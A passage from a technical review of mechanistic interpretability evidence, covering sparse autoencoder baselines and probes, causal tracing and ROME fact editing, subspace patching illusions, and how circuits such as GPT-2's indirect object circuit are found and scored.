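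The frozen encoder is the most informative baseline for labels. A label describes the texts that activate a latent, and the encoder determines which texts those are, so freezing only the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn them. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, while the average for the trained SAE was 0.90. Training the encoder clearly makes latents easier to describe. But a random encoder still yields some latents with convincing labels, so a handful of good examples is weak evidence for an SAE. These latents can even look abstract, because they are random combinations of activations from a trained network, which already contain abstract information.

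Chanin's audit gives some reason to trust sparse probing. On artificial data with known features, sparse probing scores generally rose with the quality of the SAE, but often levelled off early. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the average similarity between its directions and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On another benchmark, which measures how well an SAE can remove a misleading cue from a classifier, a perfect SAE scored below 11 of 35 trained ones.

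### Whether the features are useful

If SAEs found the concepts a network uses, their latents should be good inputs for probes, especially when data are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. They selected the latents that differed most between the two classes, trained a probe on up to 128 of them, and compared it with five ordinary methods applied directly to the network's activations.

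The study tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's options improved results on test data. To keep the comparison fair, it simulated a practitioner who chooses a method using validation data, without seeing the test results. With plenty of balanced data, the simulated practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't help when there were few training examples or when one class was much rarer than the other. When some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data, SAE probes did worse on average than logistic regression.

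A feature's label can suggest a concept when the feature detects only an English expression. One latent, labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 at identifying English sentences that contained the phrase. On French translations, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all.

Kantamneni and colleagues also showed that a weak baseline can make SAE probes look better than they are. SAE probes that read only the last token beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token, but fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every token, through a simple form of attention.

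A Google DeepMind team reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests, then tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect. A probe using a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks and datasets. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

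Smith and colleagues note two possible explanations for this. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE correctly has no latent for it, or the concept may exist and the SAE may have missed it. However, linear probes also did worse on new data when they used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some relevant information. Based on this and other negative results, the team decided to give SAE research a lower priority but keep SAEs as a tool.

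### Replies to the null results

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that these experiments don't test whether an SAE decomposes activations correctly. Even a perfect decomposition might not produce probes that generalise better, because a probe that uses few concepts isn't necessarily more robust. The objection fairly limits what the probing results show, and Kantamneni and colleagues make a similar point. But it doesn't explain the lost information or the living-room latent, which are problems with the SAEs themselves.

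Marks sees more promise in tasks where a person uses the labels to choose which latents to keep or remove. In earlier work, he and his colleagues removed a classifier's reliance on gender by deleting latents that seemed related to gender, without using any data labelled by gender. He acknowledges that simply deleting gendered words also worked well on the same task, which makes the result less impressive.

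In the same exchange, a member of the DeepMind team compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which can suggest useful hypotheses without revealing a network's true directions. The null results fit this view. Both teams used SAE latents to find flaws in their datasets, including one where AI-written text usually ended in a full stop and human-written text in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same flaw with logistic regression, so even here the advantage of SAEs may be mostly convenience.

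Another response is to train SAEs on narrower data. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that an SAE trained on all kinds of text spends its limited latents on common, generic patterns. Training only on medical text freed latents for medical features and improved reconstruction. This addresses the neglect of rare features in the artificial experiment, but in that experiment reconstruction was also high when the features were wrong. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines on the same data as any new SAE. Doing so for a medical SAE would show how much of the improvement depends on learned features.

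## Patching: where a fact or a variable is stored

Activation patching directly tests whether an activation affects the output, which a probe does not. Researchers have used it to ask where a model stores a fact, such as the location of the Space Needle, or a variable, such as which of two names came first. These questions assume that a limited part of the model stores the item, and that a patch which changes the output works through the route the model normally uses.

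### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a form of patching called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. It uses three runs of the model. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", they work as follows:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and the researchers save all its activations.
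2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle". The model loses track of the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the model continue from there.

The score of an activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

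Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

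The score also depends on the rest of the network. Suppose a model names the city only if components A and B both carry the clean signal. Restoring either one alone recovers nothing, so both score zero. If instead either one is enough, both get the full score. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that a component's patching score includes its interactions with other components as well as its own effect. These interactions are negligible when the model responds almost linearly between the clean and patched activations, and they grow with the distance between those activations.

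### From tracing to editing

Meng and colleagues tested their proposal by changing the weights. Their method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a lookup table. An activation k represents the subject, and the output Wk contains what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds an output u that would make the model answer "Paris". It then replaces W with

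W' = W + (u − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

where C summarises typical activations and keeps the disturbance to other facts small.

On 7,500 false facts, the edits made the new answer more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was rephrased. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best around layer 18, at the last token of the subject, close to where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they had correctly located the facts.

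But the algebra of the edit holds in any layer. Multiplying W' by k gives Wk + (u − Wk) = u, whatever W contained, even random numbers. The edit succeeds if some output u at that layer can change the answer, even if the layer never stored the old fact. Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

### Whether tracing predicts where edits work

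Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing one fact at a time. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and traced each one through the MLP layers. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at nine different layers and measured

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the model has become certain of it.

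Edits did not work better where tracing located the fact. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Those percentages are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But that accounts for only part of the result, which also held for other measures of success and for editing methods whose results varied more. Across four methods and five editing tasks, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

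The five tasks included erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject. The last of these closely resembles causal tracing, and it showed the strongest relation between tracing results and editing success. Even there, always editing the same early or middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

Meng and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because they compared averages. Tracing effects and edits can both be strongest in the middle layers on average without being correlated across individual facts. In GPT-J, many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method usually make their edits.

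Averages can mislead in other patching experiments too. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed important for the whole Mary and John task but was involved only when the repeated name came first in the sentence. In another case, adding a direction to a model's activations shifted its answers as intended on average, but shifted them the opposite way on a sizeable share of examples. The note recommends reporting the variation between examples alongside the average.

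### Two readings of the mismatch

Hase and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that facts have no privileged location: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a strong edit in one layer could override what five or ten others have contributed. But they note that swapping a transformer's layers usually damages the model badly, so it should matter where information enters.

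The other explanation is that tracing and editing have different purposes. Tracing is used to find activations that carry information about the answer, while editing is used to find weights that can be changed to alter the answer. An edit can therefore work even if the fact is stored elsewhere in the model.

Both explanations could be true, but the second has better support, because ROME's equation has a solution whatever the layer contains. The first is a claim about storage, and a successful edit is not evidence about that. Part of the original finding still holds. On average, ROME works better at the last token of the subject than at other tokens, as tracing suggested, although Hase and colleagues note that nobody had checked this for individual facts.

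### Patching along one direction

Patching a whole layer replaces everything the layer represents. To isolate one variable, researchers patch along a single direction v, scaled to length 1:

h_patched = h + (v·h' − v·h) v,

where h is the original activation and h' comes from the other input. They often find v by distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts the direction by gradient descent until the patches produce the desired outputs.

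Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed through a route that the model never normally uses. Their simplest example is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, y = 2·h2 + h3.

The output always equals x, which it receives through h3. Makelov and colleagues call the unit h1 causally disconnected because it varies with x but has no connection to the output. They call h2 dormant because it is connected to the output but is always 0.

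Now take x = 1 and patch in the value from x' = −1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

- The activations are h = (1, 0, 1) and h' = (−1, 0, −1).
- Their values along v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, a difference of −√2.
- The patch adds −√2·v = (−1, −1, 0), which gives (0, −1, 1).
- The output is 2·(−1) + 1 = −1.

This is the output for x' = −1, so a researcher might conclude that the direction stores x. But h3, the unit that normally carries x, did not change. The difference between the two inputs came from h1, and the effect on the output came from h2. Patching h1 alone, h2 alone, or both in full leaves the output at 1, because h2 is 0 for both inputs. The patch changes h2 only because its direction is diagonal, so the difference in h1 shifts both units.

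### A direction in GPT-2 that survives random weights

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, where the variable was whether the repeated name comes first or second. Wang and colleagues had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass this information to later heads, and that the MLP in layer 8 does not contribute significantly. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search for the variable in that MLP anyway, and also in the residual stream just after it.

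The MLP's output weights turn its 3,072 hidden activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on the output, like h1 in the small network. The researchers removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched along the rest. For the residual stream, they counted the part that the three main name-copying heads cannot read as disconnected. They also patched all the activations at each location.

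| Patch | Reduction in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, same direction without disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, all activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, same direction without disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, all activations | 123.6% | 54.8% |

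A 100% reduction means the two names are equally likely. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect in both checks, while the MLP direction lost most of its effect in one and all of it in the other. Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording.

The researchers also gave a copy of the MLP random weights, searched it with DAS, and added the resulting change in its output to the output of the real MLP. They found a direction with an even larger effect than the original one. This is a dead salmon result, because the search found a working location for the variable in an untrained layer. A random layer still passes on information from the residual stream, and its output weights can change the residual stream in almost any direction. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such directions in most MLP layers between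 two components exchanging a variable.

They recommend running DAS on the residual stream, because everything the model computes at a token position must pass through it. They also recommend checking more than the effect on the output. A researcher can remove the disconnected part, compare how much each part of the direction varies between inputs, and look for the components that write to the direction or read from it. The residual stream direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the name-copying heads are most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

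### Fact edits through dormant routes

The same paper connects these patches to ROME. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found MLP directions along which a patch from "The Colosseum is in" made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction, and patching the whole MLP had almost no effect.

A patch along v changes the MLP's output by (v·h' − v·h)Wv. A ROME edit changes it by (b·h)a, where a and b are fixed vectors. Both add a fixed vector to the output, scaled according to the activation along one direction. In layers 20 to 35, the researchers closely approximated ROME edits with a slightly more general intervention along one direction. Without the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention's rewrite scores fell below 0.001.

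An edit can therefore create a new route from activations that identify the subject to an output the layer did not produce before. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing found little evidence of them. A successful edit does not show that the layer stored the fact, though this is no defect in ROME as an editing tool, since an edit is supposed to change the model.

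### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such directions are common but object to calling them illusions. Activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so even a faithful representation of a variable will usually have a disconnected part.

Wu and colleagues use the example of h3 in the small network, which both sides agree genuinely carries x. Moving along (0, −1, 2) doesn't affect the output, because 2·(−1) + 2 = 0. Removing this disconnected part from the h3 direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this remainder keeps only 20% of the effect, so the check would wrongly reject h3.

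However, they did not rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1, as the patching formula requires. Its length is about 0.45. Once rescaled, it has the full effect, contrary to the prediction in a footnote to the reply that rescaling would make the loss worse. The check still doesn't work in this network, because the output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1). The remainder of (1, 1, 0)/√2 points the same way and has the full effect too, so the check accepts both directions. In GPT-2's MLP, the output depends on up to 768 dimensions, and the check did produce different results for different directions.

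Wu and colleagues give another description of the small network, in which it computes x − x + x. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes x to the output, (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −x, and h3 contributes x. The patch changes one of the two terms that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is equally good for the small network, but they think it is unlikely to hold for GPT-2 because it would require nearly perfect cancellation in many MLP layers.

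The two groups also disagree about whether the effect is large enough to matter. The patch produces the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. It reduces the logit difference by 46.7%, but on a typical sentence, where that difference starts at 3.3, the right name is still about six times as probable as the wrong one. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually share a task, and that three effects of this size together would change the answer.

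On the Eiffel Tower experiment, Wu and colleagues have the better argument. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may only return the other fact's answer. This criticism doesn't apply to the Mary and John experiment, because its test sentences were new.

The remaining dispute is partly about what a successful patch is meant to show. There is no illusion if the claim is that a direction can control the output. But the random-weights experiment is strong evidence that a successful patch can't establish that the model normally uses the variable at that location. The variable does reach the MLP through the residual stream, consistent with Wu and colleagues' geometric argument, but the patch works whether or not training gave the MLP any role in using it. Their own DAS experiments also point to the residual stream, where patches succeeded about 70% of the time,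 compared with 4% in the MLP.

### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists the assumptions behind causal claims from patching and argues that papers should state them. One is that the patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits. This is hard to check in an ordinary model, because nobody knows which circuits it has. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) therefore added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers stayed the same, but patches could activate them. Switching the pathways off showed which successful patches had depended on them.

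Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with three kinds of planted pathways that cause unusual activity in individual neurons. When the models had to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that", between 81% and 100% of DAS's successful patches worked mainly through the planted pathways. When the choice was between "is" and "are", the share ranged from 0.2% to 76%. DAS optimises only for the effect on the output, so nothing in its objective favours the model's own mechanism over a route that is easier to use.

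Rejecting patches that produce unusual activations may not reliably remove those that work through the wrong mechanism. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that patches often produce unusual activations, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes by activating unused pathways. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags patched activations by their Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far they lie from normal ones relative to the usual variation. Liu and Chen found this distance unreliable for identifying patches that succeeded through a planted pathway, with AUROCs from 0.28 to 0.82. On the pronoun task, two other distance measures scored below 0.5 for every model, because patches that used the wrong mechanism tended to produce activations closer to normal than genuine patches did.

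The small network shows how this can happen. Its normal activations all lie on the line (x, 0, x). The misleading patch produces (0, −1, 1), which is a distance of 1.22 from the line. The genuine patch, which changes only h3, produces (1, 0, −1), which is a distance of 1.41 from the line.

Liu and Chen had more success with later layers. They restricted each neuron there to the range of values it takes in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. For the three kinds of pathways described above, this test had AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00. It did much worse, at 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models, when each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination of values was unusual.

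In models without planted pathways, the test flagged at most 0.8% of successful patches made by standard methods. It flagged a larger share of those made by a version of DAS that had to avoid the most prominent directions. When this version had to avoid only the top direction of variation and the direction ordinary DAS had found, the test flagged 49 of its 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task in Qwen2.5-7B.

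The low rate for standard methods is good evidence against one kind of wrong mechanism, the kind that pushes individual neurons out of range. As a positive control, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to patches known to depend on planted pathways. It caught 80% to 94% of the patches that pushed individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that produced unusual combinations of activations. Patches of the second kind could therefore be common in ordinary models, and the test would miss most of them. The patches were also all in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer problems, so the result is weak evidence about directions inside MLPs.

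Liu and Chen also tried to prevent the problem in GPT-2 small by penalising DAS for causing unusual activity in later layers. On the pronoun task, the penalty reduced the share of successful patches that relied mainly on the three more visible kinds of pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. But when they barred DAS from the directions the model actually uses, it still found patches that worked, and at least 92% of those relied on the planted pathways despite the penalty.

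## The indirect object circuit: which part of the model does the task

A patch tests one location at a time, but most tasks involve many components that pass information to one another. A circuit is a claim about all of them together. The best-studied example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, a task they call indirect object identification. Anyone who asks which part of the model does this task is making all four assumptions: existence, localisation, uniqueness and use.

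### Twenty-six attention heads

A simple algorithm solves the task: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occur twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking for heads that carry out these steps. They used path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on another sentence, but only along chosen routes to later components. This separates a head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through other heads.

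Patching the direct routes to the output revealed three name movers, late heads that attend to the earlier names and copy one of them to the output. To check the copying, the researchers ran the activations of individual names through these heads' weights. For each name mover, the input name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two negative name movers make the name they attend to less likely.

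Patching the routes into the name movers revealed four S-inhibition heads, which make the name movers attend less to the repeated name, John. These heads pass on both the name and the position of its first occurrence, and the position has the larger effect. The position comes from three other groups of heads. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Previous token heads copy "John" into the activations of the word after its first occurrence, and induction heads at the second "John" attend to that word. The circuit also includes eight backup name movers, which take over when the name movers are ablated.

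The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Each head matters only at certain token positions, so the circuit contains 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. This figure leaves out the MLPs, which the researchers kept running. The model could still do the task with any one MLP other than the first removed, but not with all the later ones removed together.

### How well the circuit works alone

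With all other heads ablated, the circuit's average logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was complete. If it contains everything the model uses for the task, ablating the same heads in both should have the same effect. For a set of heads K, the incompleteness score is

|F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|,

where F is the average logit difference. The score was low when K was a random set or one of the seven groups. But a search that built up K one head at a time found sets with scores as high as 3.09, so the circuit and the model can respond very differently to the same damage.

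Faithfulness didn't single out this circuit either. A smaller version, without the backup and negative name movers, missed the model's logit difference by 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit.

The score also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They differed, for example, in whether they ablated whole components or single connections, and in what they used as replacements. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that the 26 heads recovered 96% of the gap between an empty circuit and the full model when average activations replaced the other heads' outputs, but 64% when the replacements came from individual sentences with other names. An average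 is fairly neutral, but an activation from another sentence can carry information about the wrong names. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform.

### How automated search works

Finding a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the network as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs. Since every component reads from the residual stream, there is an edge to it from every earlier component, which gives GPT-2 small about 32,000 edges. The researcher supplies sentences that involve the task, corrupted versions that don't, and a threshold τ. The algorithm then works as follows:

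1. Start with the whole network as the candidate circuit H, and go through its nodes from output to input.
2. For each edge into a node, replace what the edge carries with its value from the corrupted sentence.
3. Measure how far H's predictions now are from the full model's. The measure is the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and grows as they diverge.
4. If removing the edge increased the divergence by less than τ, remove it permanently.
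5. After the last edge, return H.

The algorithm reaches step 5 for any network, and a lower threshold gives a larger circuit. Even a network with random weights would yield a circuit at a low enough threshold, because its output depends on its input and some edges carry that dependence. The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total, so thousands of small losses can add up. A faithful circuit always exists, because the whole network counts as a perfectly faithful one, so the informative question is how small a faithful circuit can be.

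Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that researchers had already found by hand. One was for the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of them in the earlier circuit. This is good evidence that ACDC can reproduce human judgement, but Conmy and colleagues used the human circuits as the correct answers.

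The search results also depended on the settings. On two small transformers with known circuits, ACDC did poorly when it used corrupted inputs. When it replaced activations with zeros instead, it recovered one of the circuits perfectly at any threshold. In one case, the order in which it tried the edges affected the result.

### Five tests for a circuit

Shi and colleagues turned the idea of a circuit into five hypothesis tests. Below, s is a score for the task, such as the logit difference. In the three strict tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes if the data do not reject it:

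- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model are about equally likely to do better on a random input, so the probability that s(circuit) > s(model) is within 0.1 of one half.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the score of what remains is statistically independent of the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** every edge matters. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record the change in s. The null hypothesis is that removing a given edge of the original circuit changes s by more than this in over 90% of such trials.

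In the two flexible tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is nothing special, so it passes if the data reject it:

- **Sufficiency:** the circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits.
- **Partial necessity:** removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit in at most 90% of cases.

They applied these tests to six circuits. Two belonged to small transformers compiled from programs, so the correct circuit was known. The others were the indirect object and greater-than circuits and two from small trained transformers. One of those, the induction circuit, continues repeated sequences, as in completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The other predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. The strict tests gave these results:

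| Circuit | Equivalence (share of inputs where the circuit beats the model) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | pass | pass (1.000) | pass |
| Induction | fail (3%) | pass (0.669) | pass |
| Docstring | fail (10%) | fail (0.01) | pass |
| Indirect object | fail (24%) | fail (0.01) | fail |
| Greater-than | fail (7%) | fail (0.000) | fail |

Some of these entries are less certain than they look. The built-in circuits pass the equivalence test by design, because they always perform exactly as well as the full model. The docstring circuit is minimal according to the main text, but in an appendix fewer than half of its edges mattered significantly more than randomly added ones. The p-value of 0.000 comes from leaving out the added 1, the mistake that Phipson and Smyth described. A circuit can also pass a strict test because there were too few data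 to reveal a fault. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, and the induction circuit's data contained only 40 passages.

Failing the strict tests is not a serious mark against a circuit, since even a small amount of leftover information is enough to fail the independence test. The flexible tests gave more favourable results. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, a circuit has to beat at least 96 of them to pass the sufficiency test. The indirect object and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This standard is easier than it sounds, because a random circuit of that size still drops roughly a tenth of the edges that matter, but passing it does show that these circuits are far from arbitrary.

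*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) ran the same comparison on circuits from a different search method. Its indirect object circuit, which contained 0.4% of the model's nodes, was more faithful than 80% of random circuits that were up to about 60% of the model's size. However, the study repeated the random draw only ten times.

Removing any of the four circuits from the trained models did more damage than removing random edges from the rest of the network. For the indirect object and greater-than tasks, it even did more damage than removing the whole model. This happened when the removed parts were replaced with values from corrupted sentences, but not when they were replaced with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal alone can't measure a circuit's quality.

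They also removed edges from the published circuits, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20% of the edges in the indirect object circuit and 50% of those in the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. A researcher who prefers the published indirect object circuit to the smaller one therefore needs evidence other than faithfulness scores.

### Sentences the model gets wrong

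GPT-2 small ranks the wrong name above the right one in about 0.9% of the test sentences. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the 26 heads and three automatically found circuits make the same mistakes, replacing activations outside each circuit with averages. The circuits' answers matched the model's in 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but in only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. For the 26 heads, the figures were 99.5% and 15.2%. The circuit that reproduced the most errors had 6,498 edges, a fifth of the network's total.

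Overall agreement hides this gap because the model rarely makes errors. The 26 heads agree with the model on about 98.8% of all sentences, while a rule that always picked the correct name would agree on 99.1%. High agreement can't show that a circuit works the way the model does, because any other successful method would score about as well.

Errors tend to occur when the model is unsure, so even a small disturbance can reverse them. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers about which the model was equally unsure. The gap remained for every indirect object circuit they tested. When the replacements came from individual sentences, the 26 heads reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but their agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%, so they may have matched more errors partly by making more mistakes.

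The researchers then looked for the missing parts. They added 63 combinations of head and token position to the circuit and tested it on 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the model got wrong. The expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, and shifting the circuit's output towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4%. These comparisons are good evidence that the added heads contribute something specific.

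Some of that contribution comes from the object that one person gives the other. In the extended circuit, the researchers replaced the information that the added heads read from the object, such as "bone", with the same information for "snack". This restored the correct name in 107 of the 137 sentences where the extension had newly reproduced the model's error. The three-step algorithm ignores the object, so it can't fully describe how the model chooses a name.

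### Thousands of ways to run the search

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how much the circuit for this task depends on the analyst's choices. Mahale registered the plan in advance and varied seven choices, including the search objective, the ablation, the corrupted sentences and the evaluation metric. Every option came from a published implementation. A circuit also had to meet a threshold set relative to the metric, so this search could return no circuit, as it did for 8,279 of 15,840 combinations of settings.

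But whether the search found a circuit depended heavily on the metric. It found none for 0.3% of the combinations that used comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing the circuit, and none for 78% of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone.

For the 7,561 combinations that did yield a circuit, Mahale measured the overlap between every pair:

overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them.

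The mean overlap between pairs of circuits was 14%, and the median was 4%. Two random circuits of the median size, 200 edges, would overlap by about 0.3%, so the mean was about 45 times chance.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and a circuit with 10 edges can have an overlap of at most 0.001 with one that has 10,000. Given the sizes Mahale reports, the mean overlap would be about 0.29 even if every smaller circuit lay entirely inside every larger one. The observed mean of 0.14 is about half of this maximum, so the circuits agree much more than they appear to from the mean alone.

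Size also helps explain why the circuits seem to give conflicting evidence about where the computation happens. Under a rule fixed in advance, the main location was in the early layers for 48% of the circuits and in the late layers for 44%. Most of the early-layer circuits were large, and most of the late-layer ones were small. The 26 heads include both early heads that detect the repetition and late heads that copy the name, so it may be a mistake to ask for one main location. But even among circuits of the same size, Mahale found that 27% of pairs differed in their main location, compared with 38% for random circuits.

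Differences in behaviour are harder to explain away. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Low agreement is expected from the smallest circuits, which were right about half the time and so were close to guessing. But kappa was no higher than 0.047 at any size, even where the circuits were right 95% of the time, so circuits that do the task well still fail on different sentences. This fits the finding that circuits miss most of the model's own errors.

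### Scores that favour the worse circuit

If many circuits are available, researchers need a score to choose between them. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the usual faithfulness scores rank the better of two equal-sized circuits higher, where the better circuit is the one that more often gives the model's own answer on new sentences. They call it misranking when the other circuit scores higher.

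They first replaced some of the edges in the published indirect object circuit with others and compared the altered circuits with the original. When the score used activations from individual sentences, it misranked 4.4% of pairs. These pairs were practically tied, differing by an average of 0.33 percentage points, or one of 300 test runs. When the score used average activations, it misranked 33.9% of pairs, and the circuit it favoured agreed with the model 6.6 percentage points less often on average.

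The second result is partly a disagreement between ablations. Geng and colleagues always measured agreement using replacement activations from individual sentences, so a researcher who prefers averages could reject their standard. Small models with a known mechanism give more striking examples. In one, the true circuit agreed with the model 99.9% of the time. But when the replacements were zeros, the score ranked an altered circuit above the true one in 72% of pairs, and the higher-ranked circuit agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average.

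The problem also affects circuits from real searches. Across four automated methods and four tasks in trained language models, the score misranked 13% to 24% of pairs of circuits found by the same method, even though both measures used replacements from individual sentences. The average loss was between 0.9 and 2 points, so relying on the score usually meant choosing a slightly worse circuit, not a bad one.

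Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to ablation. The parts of a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the network, and replacing those signals may disrupt one circuit more than another. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. The better circuit then scored higher in 96 cases. This supports their explanation, though the search could try up to 50 restorations for each pair, which made success more likely.

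### Whether different circuits do the same thing

Two circuits can have different edges and still carry out the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. They gave five Pythia models a sequence of random words in which a target word followed a group of five words. When the group appeared again, the model had to predict the target. The researchers ran ACDC separately on rarer and more common words, three times on each model in each of five conditions, and obtained 75 circuits.

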